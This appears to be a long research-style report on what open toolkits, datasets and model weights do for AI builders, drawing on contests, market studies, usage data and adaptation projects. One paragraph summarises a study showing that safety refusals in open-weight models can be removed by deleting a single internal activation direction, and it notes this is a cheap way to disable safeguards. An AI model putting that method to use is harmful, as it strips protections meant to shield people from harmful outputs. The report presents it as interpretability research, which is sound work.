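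This is a large change, but it depends on builders learning about the better methods. According to Moonshot's card, K3's new design makes training about 2.5 times more efficient than it was for K2. Other developers can read the technical report and try to copy the design, but they have no such access to Anthropic's methods. When developers keep their improvements private, costs fall fastest for the companies that already have the best models, and a public framework helps outsiders catch up much less.

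Chip prices are harder to predict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply, yet the H100 price reported by EconoTimes rose 2.1 percent in the week to November 28. A fall from $2.95 back to $2 would save about a third, much less than a year of better methods would save at the estimated rate.

As training gets cheaper, each builder can afford models that previously only the next builder down the table could. The gap between them remains, because the large company also gets more for its $500 million. In two years the student might be able to pretrain a model as good as today's $18,000 one, but could probably still download a better one.

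## Evidence on what open toolkits do for builders

All the builders in the cost comparison have a free framework, so the comparison can't show how much the framework helps them. That is hard to measure because nearly everyone who trains models uses the same few toolkits, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with. One way to measure it is to take the tools away from some people and see how much worse they do.

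### A contest in which some teams lost their libraries

For *Nailing Prediction*, Yue, Hamilton and Bojinov ran a data science contest in which some teams could not use libraries of ready-made machine-learning models. The teams had one or two members, mostly master's students at leading US universities. They received records on water pumps in Tanzania, including each pump's location, altitude, water source and funder, and had 48 hours to build a model that predicted which pumps worked. The teams whose models scored best won prizes.

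A random draw put each team in one of two groups. According to slides by Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton, one group could use any library, while the other could not use library models more advanced than generalized linear models, a family that includes ordinary regression. This ruled out library versions of neural networks and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Restricted teams could still use libraries to prepare the data, and they could program the forbidden models themselves if they had time. Automatic checks found no rule-breaking.

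The score was log-loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. Let y be 1 if a pump works and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability the team gave to its working. Over n pumps,

log-loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A lower sum is better. For a pump that works, a prediction of 90 percent adds 0.11 to the sum, 50 percent adds 0.69, and 10 percent adds 2.30.

Teams with full access did 30 percent better, which the slides define as a share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline rather than as a reduction in error. Bojinov and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the baseline counted as 0 and the best score as 1, and the restriction lowered teams' scores by almost 0.3 on that scale. If the baseline had a log-loss of 0.69 and the best team reached 0.39, access to the libraries would lower log-loss by about 0.09, or 30 percent of the possible 0.30 improvement.

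To compare tools with data, the researchers retrained each group's winning model on smaller and smaller fractions of the training set. Losing the libraries hurt performance about as much as losing 85 to 90 percent of the data. Yue and colleagues describe this as a tenfold difference in data, which corresponds to a 90 percent loss. An 85 percent loss is a little under sevenfold.

The effect also depended on what the team members already knew. Teams with strong general skills, such as data science work experience, lost less when they had no libraries. Teams with tool-specific skills, such as practice with the popular library scikit-learn, gained most from having them. A single measure combining all the skills made no difference to the effect. The winning team without libraries focused on constructing informative variables from the raw records, while the winning team with libraries tried several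 ready-made tree-based models and kept the best one. Yue and colleagues call the mechanism "Tools-as-Skill", meaning that a library contains some of the expertise a data scientist would otherwise need, but people have to learn how to use the library.

This is good evidence that libraries matter, though how much is uncertain. Only 68 of the 122 entries that started, 61 in each group, submitted a score. The researchers found no sign that dropouts or differences in effort explained the result. Dividing 68 scores by both group and skill leaves few in each category, so the findings on skill are less certain than the main one. The gap would also shrink without the 48-hour limit, because a good programmer with a month to spare could write a random forest by hand.

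The contest probably understates how much toolkits help builders of large models, because a framework for training language models on hundreds of chips would take far longer than a month to write by hand. The contest also gave every team the same data and an online notebook to run code in, whereas most builders have to find their own.

### How the stock market valued TensorFlow

When Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, any company could start using it. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) examines whether employers profited as deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, became easier to learn. Rock combined more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn with the accounts and share prices of publicly traded companies for each quarter from 2014 to 2017. Rock excluded Google because it had made the decision to release TensorFlow.

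The main method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect = (AI firms after − AI firms before) − (other firms after − other firms before)

If firms with AI staff gained $500 million each on average and the others gained $300 million, the estimated effect would be $200 million. That estimate is right only if both groups would have gained the same amount on average without TensorFlow. Rock's version uses the number of AI skills each firm's employees list instead of sorting firms into two groups. It also adjusts for the firm's assets, its workers' education and other technical skills, lasting differences between firms, and whatever affected all firms in a given quarter.

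The usually quoted figure of about $11 million comes from the version of this analysis with the most controls for other skills. Other versions give quite different results.

| Analysis | Extra market value after the release |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, with the most controls for other skills | $11.2 million per 1% more AI skills |
| The same approach, also adjusting for the previous quarter's market value | $7.2 million per 1% |
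| Difference-in-differences without the fifth of firms with the most AI skills | $3.1 million to $3.3 million per 1% |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences, any AI skills (605 firms) | $1.6 billion per firm |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences, deep learning skills (60 firms) | $14.3 billion per firm |

Even the $11.2 million estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 million to $20 million. Most of the effect disappears when the top fifth of firms is excluded, and what remains is only weakly significant.

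The synthetic method compares AI firms with a weighted mix of other firms whose market value had followed a similar path before the release. Its largest estimate, a gain of $14.3 billion for each of 60 firms, is hard to believe because it implies that one free toolkit and the new skills that came with it added about $860 billion in market value. Companies that already employed deep learning specialists in 2015 were probably mostly large technology companies, and there were many other reasons for their shares to rise over the next two years.

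### Why cheaper skills raise the value of existing assets

In Rock's model, a worker learns deep learning if the extra pay is greater than the cost of learning it. That is,

w₁ − w₀ > c/θ

where w₁ and w₀ are pay with and without the skill, c is the cost of learning, and θ is the worker's ability. TensorFlow lowered c, so more people found the skill worth learning. LinkedIn members did begin adding deep learning to their profiles much faster from late 2015.

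Employers gain from cheaper specialists if they already have the other things those specialists need. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (2018), Rock said that a company may have everything it needs to use a new technology except the people. Suppose a retailer has already paid to collect sales data and build the systems to store it. Its forecasting project earns $15 million a year and the specialists cost $10 million, leaving a profit of $5 million. If investors expect a free toolkit to lower the specialists' cost to $7 million, they expect a profit of $8 million. At a 10 percent discount rate, the project's value rises from $50 million to $80 million, even though its forecasts are no better. A rival without the data can hire specialists at the same lower cost but still has to collect the data first.

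A builder needs data and systems to make the released toolkit useful, so they are complements to it. When the toolkit becomes free and people who know how to use it become easier to hire, whoever owns the scarce complements can keep part of the gain.

This would also explain why Rock found that firms with more AI skills did not produce significantly more revenue or value added in 2014 to 2017 than their assets and workforce would predict. Investors who expect costs to fall can push up share prices years before that happens. But the same pattern would appear if investors were too excited about AI. Rock adjusted for recent growth in each firm's value to reduce this problem, though this can't remove it entirely. Rock also reached the cheaper-talent explanation largely by ruling out the alternatives.

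Some of the checks support the finding. The market value linked to other skills, such as advertising and management, did not jump when TensorFlow was released. The gains went to companies that had already invested in AI, not to those that merely employed many people in jobs that machine learning could affect. If anything, the latter lost value later. The timing is less conclusive, because the data are quarterly and other AI news came out in the same months. Rock accepts that something other than TensorFlow might have caused the sudden growth in AI skills.

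### Interviews with people who build models

Langenkamp and Yue (2022), in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, studied how open tools affect the people who use them. In a summary of this research, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell report that interviews with 23 users of PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX pointed to three main effects.

The first effect is standardization. In 2016 several frameworks had large shares of users, but by 2022 practitioners in the West had mostly settled on these three. The frameworks had also become more alike, since TensorFlow had adopted PyTorch's style of programming. Shared tools made it easier for researchers to use each other's models.

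Toolkits also speed up experiments and can make new kinds possible. TensorFlow originally required a programmer to lay out the whole network before running any data through it. PyTorch runs each line immediately, so the network can have a different shape for each input. This suits a Tree-LSTM, a network whose structure follows the grammar of the sentence it is processing. Such designs were certainly awkward to program under the older approach, though Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's description of them as "previously unimaginable" seems too strong.

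The third effect is a community of users who answer each other's questions, write teaching materials and fix bugs. Some become major contributors, and the company behind the toolkit later hires them.

Interviews are good for identifying mechanisms like these but can't measure their size. In a master's thesis, also called *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, Langenkamp estimated that each dollar spent on open machine-learning software creates at least $100 of economic value worldwide. This ratio is an average, so it doesn't show how much value another dollar would create today or who would benefit.

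### Did good tools help deep learning beat its rivals?

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that deep learning is dominant partly because of its tools. They compare PyTorch with Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. PyTorch users can solve most technical problems with a single web search. The two researchers found Fast Downward harder to install, and most of their searches for help with bugs turned up nothing, so they had to use its forum. Small annoyances like these had led several interviewees to choose PyTorch over TensorFlow, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think such annoyances also influence which problems researchers work on.

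Hiring could reinforce the difference between deep learning and other approaches. Better tools let more companies use deep learning, those companies hire more specialists, and the specialists improve the tools. The paper reports more than 15,000 advertisements on the job site Indeed that mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and eight for automated planning.

All of this would also happen if deep learning simply worked better, because companies pay engineers to improve tools for methods they already find useful. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell admit that nobody can easily tell how far the alternatives would have come with similar resources. The tools probably widened deep learning's lead and made it harder for researchers to justify working on anything else. They are much less likely to have created that lead, given how much language models have improved since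 2022.

### The forecasts for 2027

To make their research more accountable, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell published five forecasts with probabilities.

| Forecast | Probability | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and JAX will be two of the top three frameworks outside China in January 2027 | 75% | Not yet due; Papers with Code, the website meant to settle it, closed in 2025 |
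| Python will be the most popular language for machine learning in 2027 | 90% | Not yet due, but looks safe |
| ONNX will become the dominant intermediate representation, a common format between frameworks and the software that runs models on chips | 70% | Has no deadline or clear test |
| None of the five largest publicly disclosed language models will be open-sourced between 2023 and 2027 | 80% | Almost certainly wrong, if open weights count |
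| The three most popular platforms for data tools will be largely proprietary in 2027 | 70% | Not yet due; depends on how one measures popularity |

The fourth forecast has probably failed because of Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and few developers of closed models disclose how large theirs are, so it is very likely among the five largest language models of known size. On a strict reading, the forecast could still hold, because K3 does not meet the Open Source AI Definition. But that definition was written after the forecast, which seems to have been about models with downloadable weights.

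Forecasts made with 80 percent confidence should fail one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor judgment. The paper also predicted that attention would move from frameworks to tools for large pretrained models, and serving software such as vLLM is a good example of that change. The forecast that failed was about whether companies would give away the largest models.

### Newcomers and incumbents

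Toolkits seem to let more people build AI systems, as Brookings argued. The contest supports this, though libraries helped most when people already knew how to use them. A free toolkit is therefore more useful with good documentation and training than on its own.

Incumbents that sponsor toolkits also gain, because they can hire people who already know their tools and sell users what they need next. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell point out that wider use of machine learning increases demand for cloud computing. Hugging Face gave away popular software for language models, then charged customers for training and running models and for consulting. *Predictive analytics pays off with complementary investments* (2021) describes a study of manufacturers in which the companies that benefited from predictive software had also invested in computing equipment, educated workers or efficient production.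 This is consistent with the argument that toolkit users need other things to benefit from the software.

This evidence does not establish that incumbents gain more than newcomers. Rock followed the same public companies from 2014 to 2017, so the data could not include start-ups founded because TensorFlow was free. Rock also lacked detailed pay records, so could not tell how much of the benefit went to workers. The contest measured prediction quality, and nobody in it owned a business.

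Researchers also disagree about why companies release toolkits. The usual explanation is that they give one thing away to profit from its complements. Yue (2024), in *Essays on Open Science and Open Software in Firm Innovation*, argues that this fails to explain recent developments in AI, and looks for other reasons, including who controls the technology. This argument is compatible with Rock's finding, because a company can profit from owning complements to a toolkit regardless of why the toolkit was released, and the firms in Rock's study had no part in Google's decision.

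### Whether coding agents reduce the need for toolkits

Public toolkits might matter less if AI agents can write new frameworks on request. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nvidia in *VibeTensor*. Over about two months, coding agents wrote a framework modeled on PyTorch, with roughly 63,500 lines of core code and 54,000 lines of tests. People set the goals but did not review individual changes. The agents compiled the code, ran the tests and kept the changes that passed.

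VibeTensor trained three small models, including a language model on Shakespeare, and they improved much as they did in PyTorch. But training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long. On an H100, the language model took 5.8 times as long. If that slowdown applied to the $172,000 pretraining run in the cost comparison, the run would cost about $1 million, so using PyTorch would save more than $800,000. VibeTensor couldn't do that run, because it lacks a full system for training across many chips. In a small test, four chips processed only 1.7 times as many examples per second as one.

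Some of the bugs would be hard for a user to notice. In one case, the software reused chip memory without clearing it, and training went wrong only after many steps, even though each operation looked correct on its own. Elsewhere, a safeguard against conflicts made independent calculations wait for each other, which left fast chip code idle. Xu and colleagues warn against using VibeTensor in production. Coding agents have improved since January, and a new attempt would probably go better. But the agents in this attempt could copy from PyTorch and check their answers against it, and their job would have been much harder without an open toolkit.

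In everyday work, coding agents mostly build on libraries a project already uses. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that five coding agents proposed to public projects. The agents imported at least one library in 29.5 percent of the changes but added a new dependency, a library the project did not already use, in only 1.3 percent. Many of the changes were small edits to existing programs, so the low figure does not mean that agents wrote their own replacements. In Go, for example, agents relied heavily on the language's built-in library, as Go programmers do.

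Agents could also change who benefits from a toolkit. In the pump contest, the teams that knew how to use libraries benefited most from them, and an agent can now supply much of that knowledge. But an agent could also write a random forest for a restricted team in minutes, so losing the library would matter less. Rerunning the contest with agents available to both groups could show which effect is larger.

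Agents may also use open software heavily while reducing what its maintainers get in return. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which developers invest in creating a program, discover how good it is, and publish it only if they expect enough in return. They benefit when people use the program directly, read the documentation and perhaps buy something. Agents make the software easier to use but replace this direct use. In the model, fewer developers then publish their work, and users can end up worse off despite having better AI.

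Koren and colleagues give the example of Tailwind, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue close to 80 percent. One case can't show that agents caused the whole fall, and the model's pessimistic result depends on the assumption that maintainers earn money only through direct contact with users. When Koren and colleagues assumed instead that only professional developers use agents, developers in the model published more software, and its average quality rose.

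Large companies pay for much of the work on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and do not rely on documentation traffic to recoup the money. Many smaller libraries that builders use alongside them have no such sponsor, so they are more likely to end up in Tailwind's position.

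## Evidence on what open datasets and weights do for builders

A builder with a free toolkit still needs text to train on, and turning the web into a good training set takes a lot of work. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face made a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a project that has collected and published web pages since 2007.

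### Making a public training set

The team worked in this order:

1. Extract the text. Common Crawl offers ready-made text versions of its pages, but they keep too many menus and other clutter. The team went back to the original pages, which cost more but produced better models.
2. Filter it. A blocklist removed adult sites, a classifier kept only English, and simple rules dropped repetitive or garbled pages. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
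3. Remove near-duplicates, which left 20 trillion.
4. Filter again with stricter rules. One rule drops a page if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation. This left 15 trillion.
5. Mask email and IP addresses, then publish the data with the code and a record of the choices behind it.

Comparing every pair of pages for step 3 would take far too long, so the team used a method called MinHash. It gives each page 112 numerical fingerprints, in 14 groups of eight. Take all the five-word sequences in two pages, and let s be the share that appears in both. Any one fingerprint matches with probability s, and the method treats the pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of that is

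P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Pages that share 90 percent of their sequences are almost certain to count as duplicates. At 75 percent the chance is 77 percent, and at 50 percent it is 5 percent.

Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better than removing them across all the snapshots at once. The team tried the broader method first, and it deleted up to 90 percent of the content in the oldest snapshots, yet models trained on the result hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the surviving pages were worse than the deleted ones, with more ads and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online, reappear in later snapshots and so get removed as duplicates.

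Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to compare their options for FineWeb, using about 80,000 hours on H100 chips. At the hourly price of $2.95 used in the cost comparison, that is $236,000, more than the $172,000 for pretraining the 7-billion-weight model. Anyone who downloads FineWeb benefits from those tests for free.

Open weights also helped make open data. The team used Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a classifier that needed much less compute on those scores and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The 1.3 trillion tokens that passed became FineWeb-Edu. Small models trained on it scored 57 percent on ARC, a test of school science questions, compared with 46 percent for models trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb.

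Builders who download a free dataset may still lack rights to the text in it. FineWeb's license covers the collection, but the copyright in each page still belongs to whoever wrote it. An earlier public dataset, the Pile, was taken offline because of copyright complaints. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid copyright problems by collecting 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. They left out several popular sources because they could not trust the license labels, and they checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand.

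Open datasets help builders much less in less common languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends FineWeb's method to 1,868 combinations of language and script, but for many of the smaller languages almost all the text comes from the Bible or Wikipedia, and better filtering can't add text that isn't online.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, released the dataset LAION-5B in 2022 for training image generators and other vision models. It was a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Users had to download the images themselves.

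In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries in LAION's list appeared to link to child sexual abuse material, and outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes a search that mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. The search was possible because LAION had published the list.

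LAION took the dataset down that month. In August 2024 it published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and other partners, or about one link in 2.6 million. Ordinary spot checks were unlikely to find the problem, because a random sample of 10,000 entries would have had a 0.4 percent chance of including even one of these links.

Taking down the original stopped new downloads from LAION but did not affect existing copies. People who had copies could compare the old list with the new one and delete the links that had been removed. Trained models were harder to fix. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator, had been trained on part of LAION-5B, and deleting links from the dataset did not change its weights. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on it unless they had added safeguards. The company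 Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but other people still had copies.

A serious bug in PyTorch is easier to deal with than unwanted images in a model's training data, because users can install a corrected version. Reliably removing the influence of those images requires training the model again without them.

### What investors expected from DeepSeek's weights

Builders who use released weights don't have to prepare the pretraining data or do the pretraining themselves. In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) used DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 to see whether companies that could use the new model became more valuable, much as Rock did with the release of TensorFlow.

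Zhao took 3,474 listed US companies, leaving out AI developers and hardware makers. A company counted as highly exposed to generative AI if anyone had mentioned the subject on its earnings calls in 2023 or 2024. This is a low bar, but only 733 companies met it. For each company, Zhao calculated the cumulative abnormal return:

CAR = Σ (actual daily return − expected daily return)

The sum covers the six trading days from January 21 to 28. The expected return depends on how the whole market moved, how small companies did compared with large ones, and how cheap shares did compared with expensive ones. If a share rose 3 percent over the period and its expected return was 2 percent, its abnormal return was about 1 percent.

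After adjustments for size, profitability, industry and other differences, the highly exposed companies earned 1.2 percentage points more than the rest. Companies that had talked only about older kinds of AI did not gain. The effect was stronger for small, young and financially constrained companies. It was also stronger for companies in competitive industries, heavy spenders on research, and providers of business or personal services, three groups that Zhao treats as likely to have private information to protect. The AI developers and hardware makers lost 4.6 percent on average.

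These results fit the idea that open weights help builders who are short of money or cannot send their data to another company. But DeepSeek was also cheap. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens when a comparable OpenAI model cost $60, and competitors cut their prices within weeks. A company with little cash could benefit from these lower prices without downloading any weights. The privacy result is better evidence about the weights themselves, because a low price does not help a company that cannot send its data elsewhere. Even so, service and research companies may simply have more work that a language model can do.

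The statistics also come from a single week. Shares in similar companies tend to rise and fall together, so the 733 companies provide much less evidence than 733 independent observations would. Zhao's adjustment for industry helps with this, as does the absence of a similar gap in the week before the release. The gap did not reverse over the following month.

Zhao's estimate of the total gain, about $200 billion, is probably too high. It applies the 1.2 percent gain to the exposed companies' combined value of $16.7 trillion. The largest companies must account for most of that value, and Zhao's results show a weaker effect for large companies.

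Some evidence suggests that companies acted on the release. Exposed companies were more likely to discuss adopting open models on later calls and to use DeepSeek in code they published. Zhao also questioned more than 900 Chinese companies on public investor forums. About 23 percent replied that they had deployed DeepSeek, and another 32 percent said they planned to. These figures may be too high, because companies answering investors in public have a reason to sound up to date.

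### Why most users paid for closed models in 2025

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied what people bought on the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They counted a model as open if its weights were available.

Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks a year later. The average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Competition between companies hosting open models explains much of the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

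Yet closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue. One of Nagle and Yue's examples is GPT-4.1, which scored lower than an open Qwen model on both science and coding but cost $2.00 per million tokens, compared with $0.18 for Qwen. A company spending $10,000 a month on GPT-4.1 could have bought the same number of tokens from Qwen for $900. The saving would be smaller if Qwen needed more tokens for the same task.

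One simulation replaced closed models with open ones wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. Average prices fell by about 70 percent. Scaled up from OpenRouter, which has around 1 percent of the market or less, the savings came to an estimated $24.8 billion for 2025. In a reverse calculation that removed open models, the people already using them would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more, partly because some closed models were cheap too.

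Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why users stayed with closed models, but their data cannot show how much each one mattered. Companies may have built their prompts around one model's behavior, or want a large supplier to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Some managers wrongly believed that a Chinese model would send their data to China even when it ran on their own machines. Benchmarks might also miss qualities that customers care about. Because Nagle and Yue say that users may have had good reasons, quoting the $24.8 billion as money wasted would go further than their paper does. Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Frank Nagle*, and the foundation promotes open models.

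Later data from OpenRouter and from Vercel, another service that passes requests on to many models, look very different.

| Service and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter |

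The July figures are from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), which counts only four open-weight developers. The August figures are from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the November figures are from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

Closed models no longer account for most of the volume on OpenRouter. OpenRouter attributes the change to open models becoming good enough to run agents, which use huge numbers of tokens because they reread their own work many times. Total volume grew 25-fold in a year, so much of the shift must come from new work rather than from existing customers switching models.

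Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money, perhaps because they are better. In coding, Vercel found that DeepSeek handled almost a third of the tokens, while Anthropic collected more than 80 percent of the spending. Changing models on Vercel takes one line of code, so most of Anthropic's customers there are probably paying for quality. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' most impressive improvements. Some benchmarks do show a gap, though. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents, while the best open model scored 67.9 percent.

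This makes benchmark error a more convincing explanation than brand loyalty for the 2025 puzzle, at least for difficult work. Open weights have mainly made large volumes of routine work cheap for builders.

### Two groups that started from other people's weights

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models and adapt them to local languages. The article gives no example, but researchers have adapted open models in this way.

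*Lugha-Llama* (Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) adapted Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to African languages by training it on another 10 billion tokens. By the formula in the cost comparison, this takes about 330 chip-hours, or roughly $1,000. Meta had pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million by the same method. Starting from scratch would also have been hard because these languages have far fewer than 15 trillion tokens of text online.

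The resulting models did better than others of similar size on IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages. Surprisingly, the best training mix included English educational text from FineWeb-Edu. To find out why, the researchers translated some of it into Swahili and trained on that instead. They concluded that the improvement came mainly from the text's content rather than its language. The project therefore depended on an open dataset as well as open weights.

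Having a model's weights lets safety researchers examine its internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), including researchers at ETH Zurich, the University of Maryland and MIT, studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. They recorded the internal activity of 13 open-weight models as the models read harmful and harmless requests, and calculated the average difference between the two sets of recordings. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this pattern, and refused harmless ones too when they added it.

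Pretraining one of the 13 models, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, would cost about $13 million at current prices. Paying for access to a closed model would not have helped, because a normal API returns text and not the model's internal activity. The discovery also gives people a cheap way to disable safeguards.

Both projects succeeded, which shows that outsiders can do valuable work with weights they could not have produced. But two successes cannot establish how often such attempts work, because failed adaptations are less likely to be published.

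### Is adapting a model the same as being able to build one?

Marcus's comparison of open weights to a cake without the recipe suggests an objection to both cases. On this view, the language researchers have gained a better model but not the ability to build, because they depend on what Meta put into Llama and could not make another one.

How much this matters depends on what they want to change.

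| Feature of the model | What a builder with only the weights can do |
|---|---|
| Tone, format and when it refuses | Change it cheaply |
| Skill in a language or subject | Improve it, given enough suitable text |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Replace or extend it, but the model then needs more training |
| Basic design and size | Make limited changes, such as removing layers |
| The text it originally learned from | Nothing, short of pretraining again |

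A model's tokenizer can be a lasting handicap for rarer languages. Developers fit it to their own data, so it often splits words from these languages into many small pieces. A sentence then takes more tokens, and more computation to process, than the same sentence in English.

Kandpal and colleagues show what a group gains by training a model from scratch. They chose every data source, trained their own tokenizer, and used the Common Pile to train two 7-billion-weight models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The second matches the $172,000 run in the cost comparison. Because the data included some text resembling test questions, they also retrained a small model without that text to see whether it had inflated the scores, a check that someone who has only downloaded Llama cannot run. They found little difference.

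Comma's results also show how much the original training text matters. The model did well on academic knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, probably because few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports have open licenses. Fine-tuning might fix part of such a weakness if the builder knew about it and had the right text.

But their independence left them with a less capable model. The larger Comma model performed about as well as Llama 2 7B, from 2023. On most tests it scored lower than Qwen3 8B, which anyone can download. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens, a run that would cost about $3.5 million at current prices, 20 times as much as Comma's.

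The Comma team also relied heavily on other people's work. They trained with Meta's toolkit Lingua, based their design on Llama, cleaned their text with Ai2's software and transcribed videos with OpenAI's open-weight speech model, Whisper. Almost everyone in AI uses parts made by others, so doing so shouldn't disqualify a group as a builder.

The objection is strongest when a builder needs a new base model. If Meta stopped releasing models, the Lugha-Llama researchers could keep using and improving the one they have, but they could not make a more capable base model. The Comma team could change the data and train a new model if someone paid for the chips.

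## Measuring how a release is adopted

The Comma team trained with Meta's toolkit, and the Lugha-Llama researchers started from Meta's weights. Many such choices together determine which releases other builders come to depend on. Each choice also affects later ones, because a popular release has more help available, more compatible software and more people who know how to use it.

### How adoption spreads

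A framework and a model family go through much the same steps, but the steps matter to different degrees.

1. People install it. A beginner can usually install PyTorch with one command. With a model, the main obstacle is memory, so developers release several sizes and other people publish compressed copies that fit on a laptop.

2. Teachers write tutorials and courses. Learning a framework takes weeks, and students take that knowledge to their next project. Most chat models accept the same kinds of requests, so a new model needs much less teaching, except for people who want to fine-tune it.

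3. Researchers publish code with their papers. Anyone who extends that code will probably keep its framework. Researchers also tend to test new methods on the models that earlier papers used, so that they can compare results.

4. Other software comes to depend on it. The serving program vLLM uses PyTorch, so people who install vLLM get PyTorch too. A new model needs vLLM's developers, or its own, to add support for its design.

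5. Chip makers and programmers add hardware support. A framework needs fast code for every type of chip. Weights can run on any chip with enough memory and suitable software.

6. Employers hire for it. Job advertisements that ask for PyTorch give people a reason to learn it. Employers have less reason to ask for experience with one model family, because most of what a person learns from using one carries over to the others.

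A dataset spreads when builders copy a training recipe that includes it. They can switch to different data for their next model.

### How PyTorch overtook TensorFlow

Google released TensorFlow more than a year before Facebook released PyTorch. PyTorch ran code line by line, while TensorFlow originally required users to define the whole calculation as a graph before running it.

```
# Original TensorFlow
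x = tf.placeholder(tf.float32)
y = x * x + 1
print(y)                      # describes an operation; no number yet
with tf.Session() as s:
    print(s.run(y, {x: 3.0})) # 10.0

# PyTorch
x = torch.tensor(3.0)
y = x * x + 1
print(y)                      # tensor(10.)
```

Software that has the whole graph can rearrange it to run faster, and a company can send the graph to a phone or server without the Python program that created it. But programmers could not easily look at intermediate results, and an error often appeared far from the line that caused it. Several people told Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell that they had moved to PyTorch because they found graphs counterintuitive.

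The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* noted that PyTorch's approach leaves less room for optimization, yet many users reported that it was at least as fast as TensorFlow. TensorFlow had also replaced its recommended programming interface several times, which made old code and tutorials less useful.

TensorFlow 2.0, released in 2019, ran code line by line by default. That removed most of its design difference from PyTorch, but The Gradient predicted that any move back to TensorFlow would be slow. Most researchers already used PyTorch, so PyTorch code was easier to find, authors who wanted readers to use their code had a reason to publish in it, and collaborators would probably prefer it.

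In June 2022, 62 percent of the public code for research papers used PyTorch, 7 percent used TensorFlow and 1 percent used JAX. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell took these figures from the website Papers with Code. They thought the figure for JAX understated its growth, since Google's laboratory DeepMind had publicly adopted it. Among papers that used one of the three, PyTorch's share was 89 percent.

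The latest comparable figure for PyTorch is about 70 percent, from Towards AI's *AI Framework Wars*, a blog post that also cites Papers with Code. Nobody can update the series now that the website has closed. The post also cites a 2023 Stack Overflow survey in which 8.41 percent of developers used TensorFlow. This doesn't show that TensorFlow had recovered from 7 percent, which was its share of papers.

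Code published with papers is also a poor guide to what companies run. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* reported on a survey of more than 1,300 people about AI in business. About half used TensorFlow or scikit-learn, and a third used PyTorch or Keras. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) still found that researchers favored PyTorch, while TensorFlow had more complete tools for running finished products.

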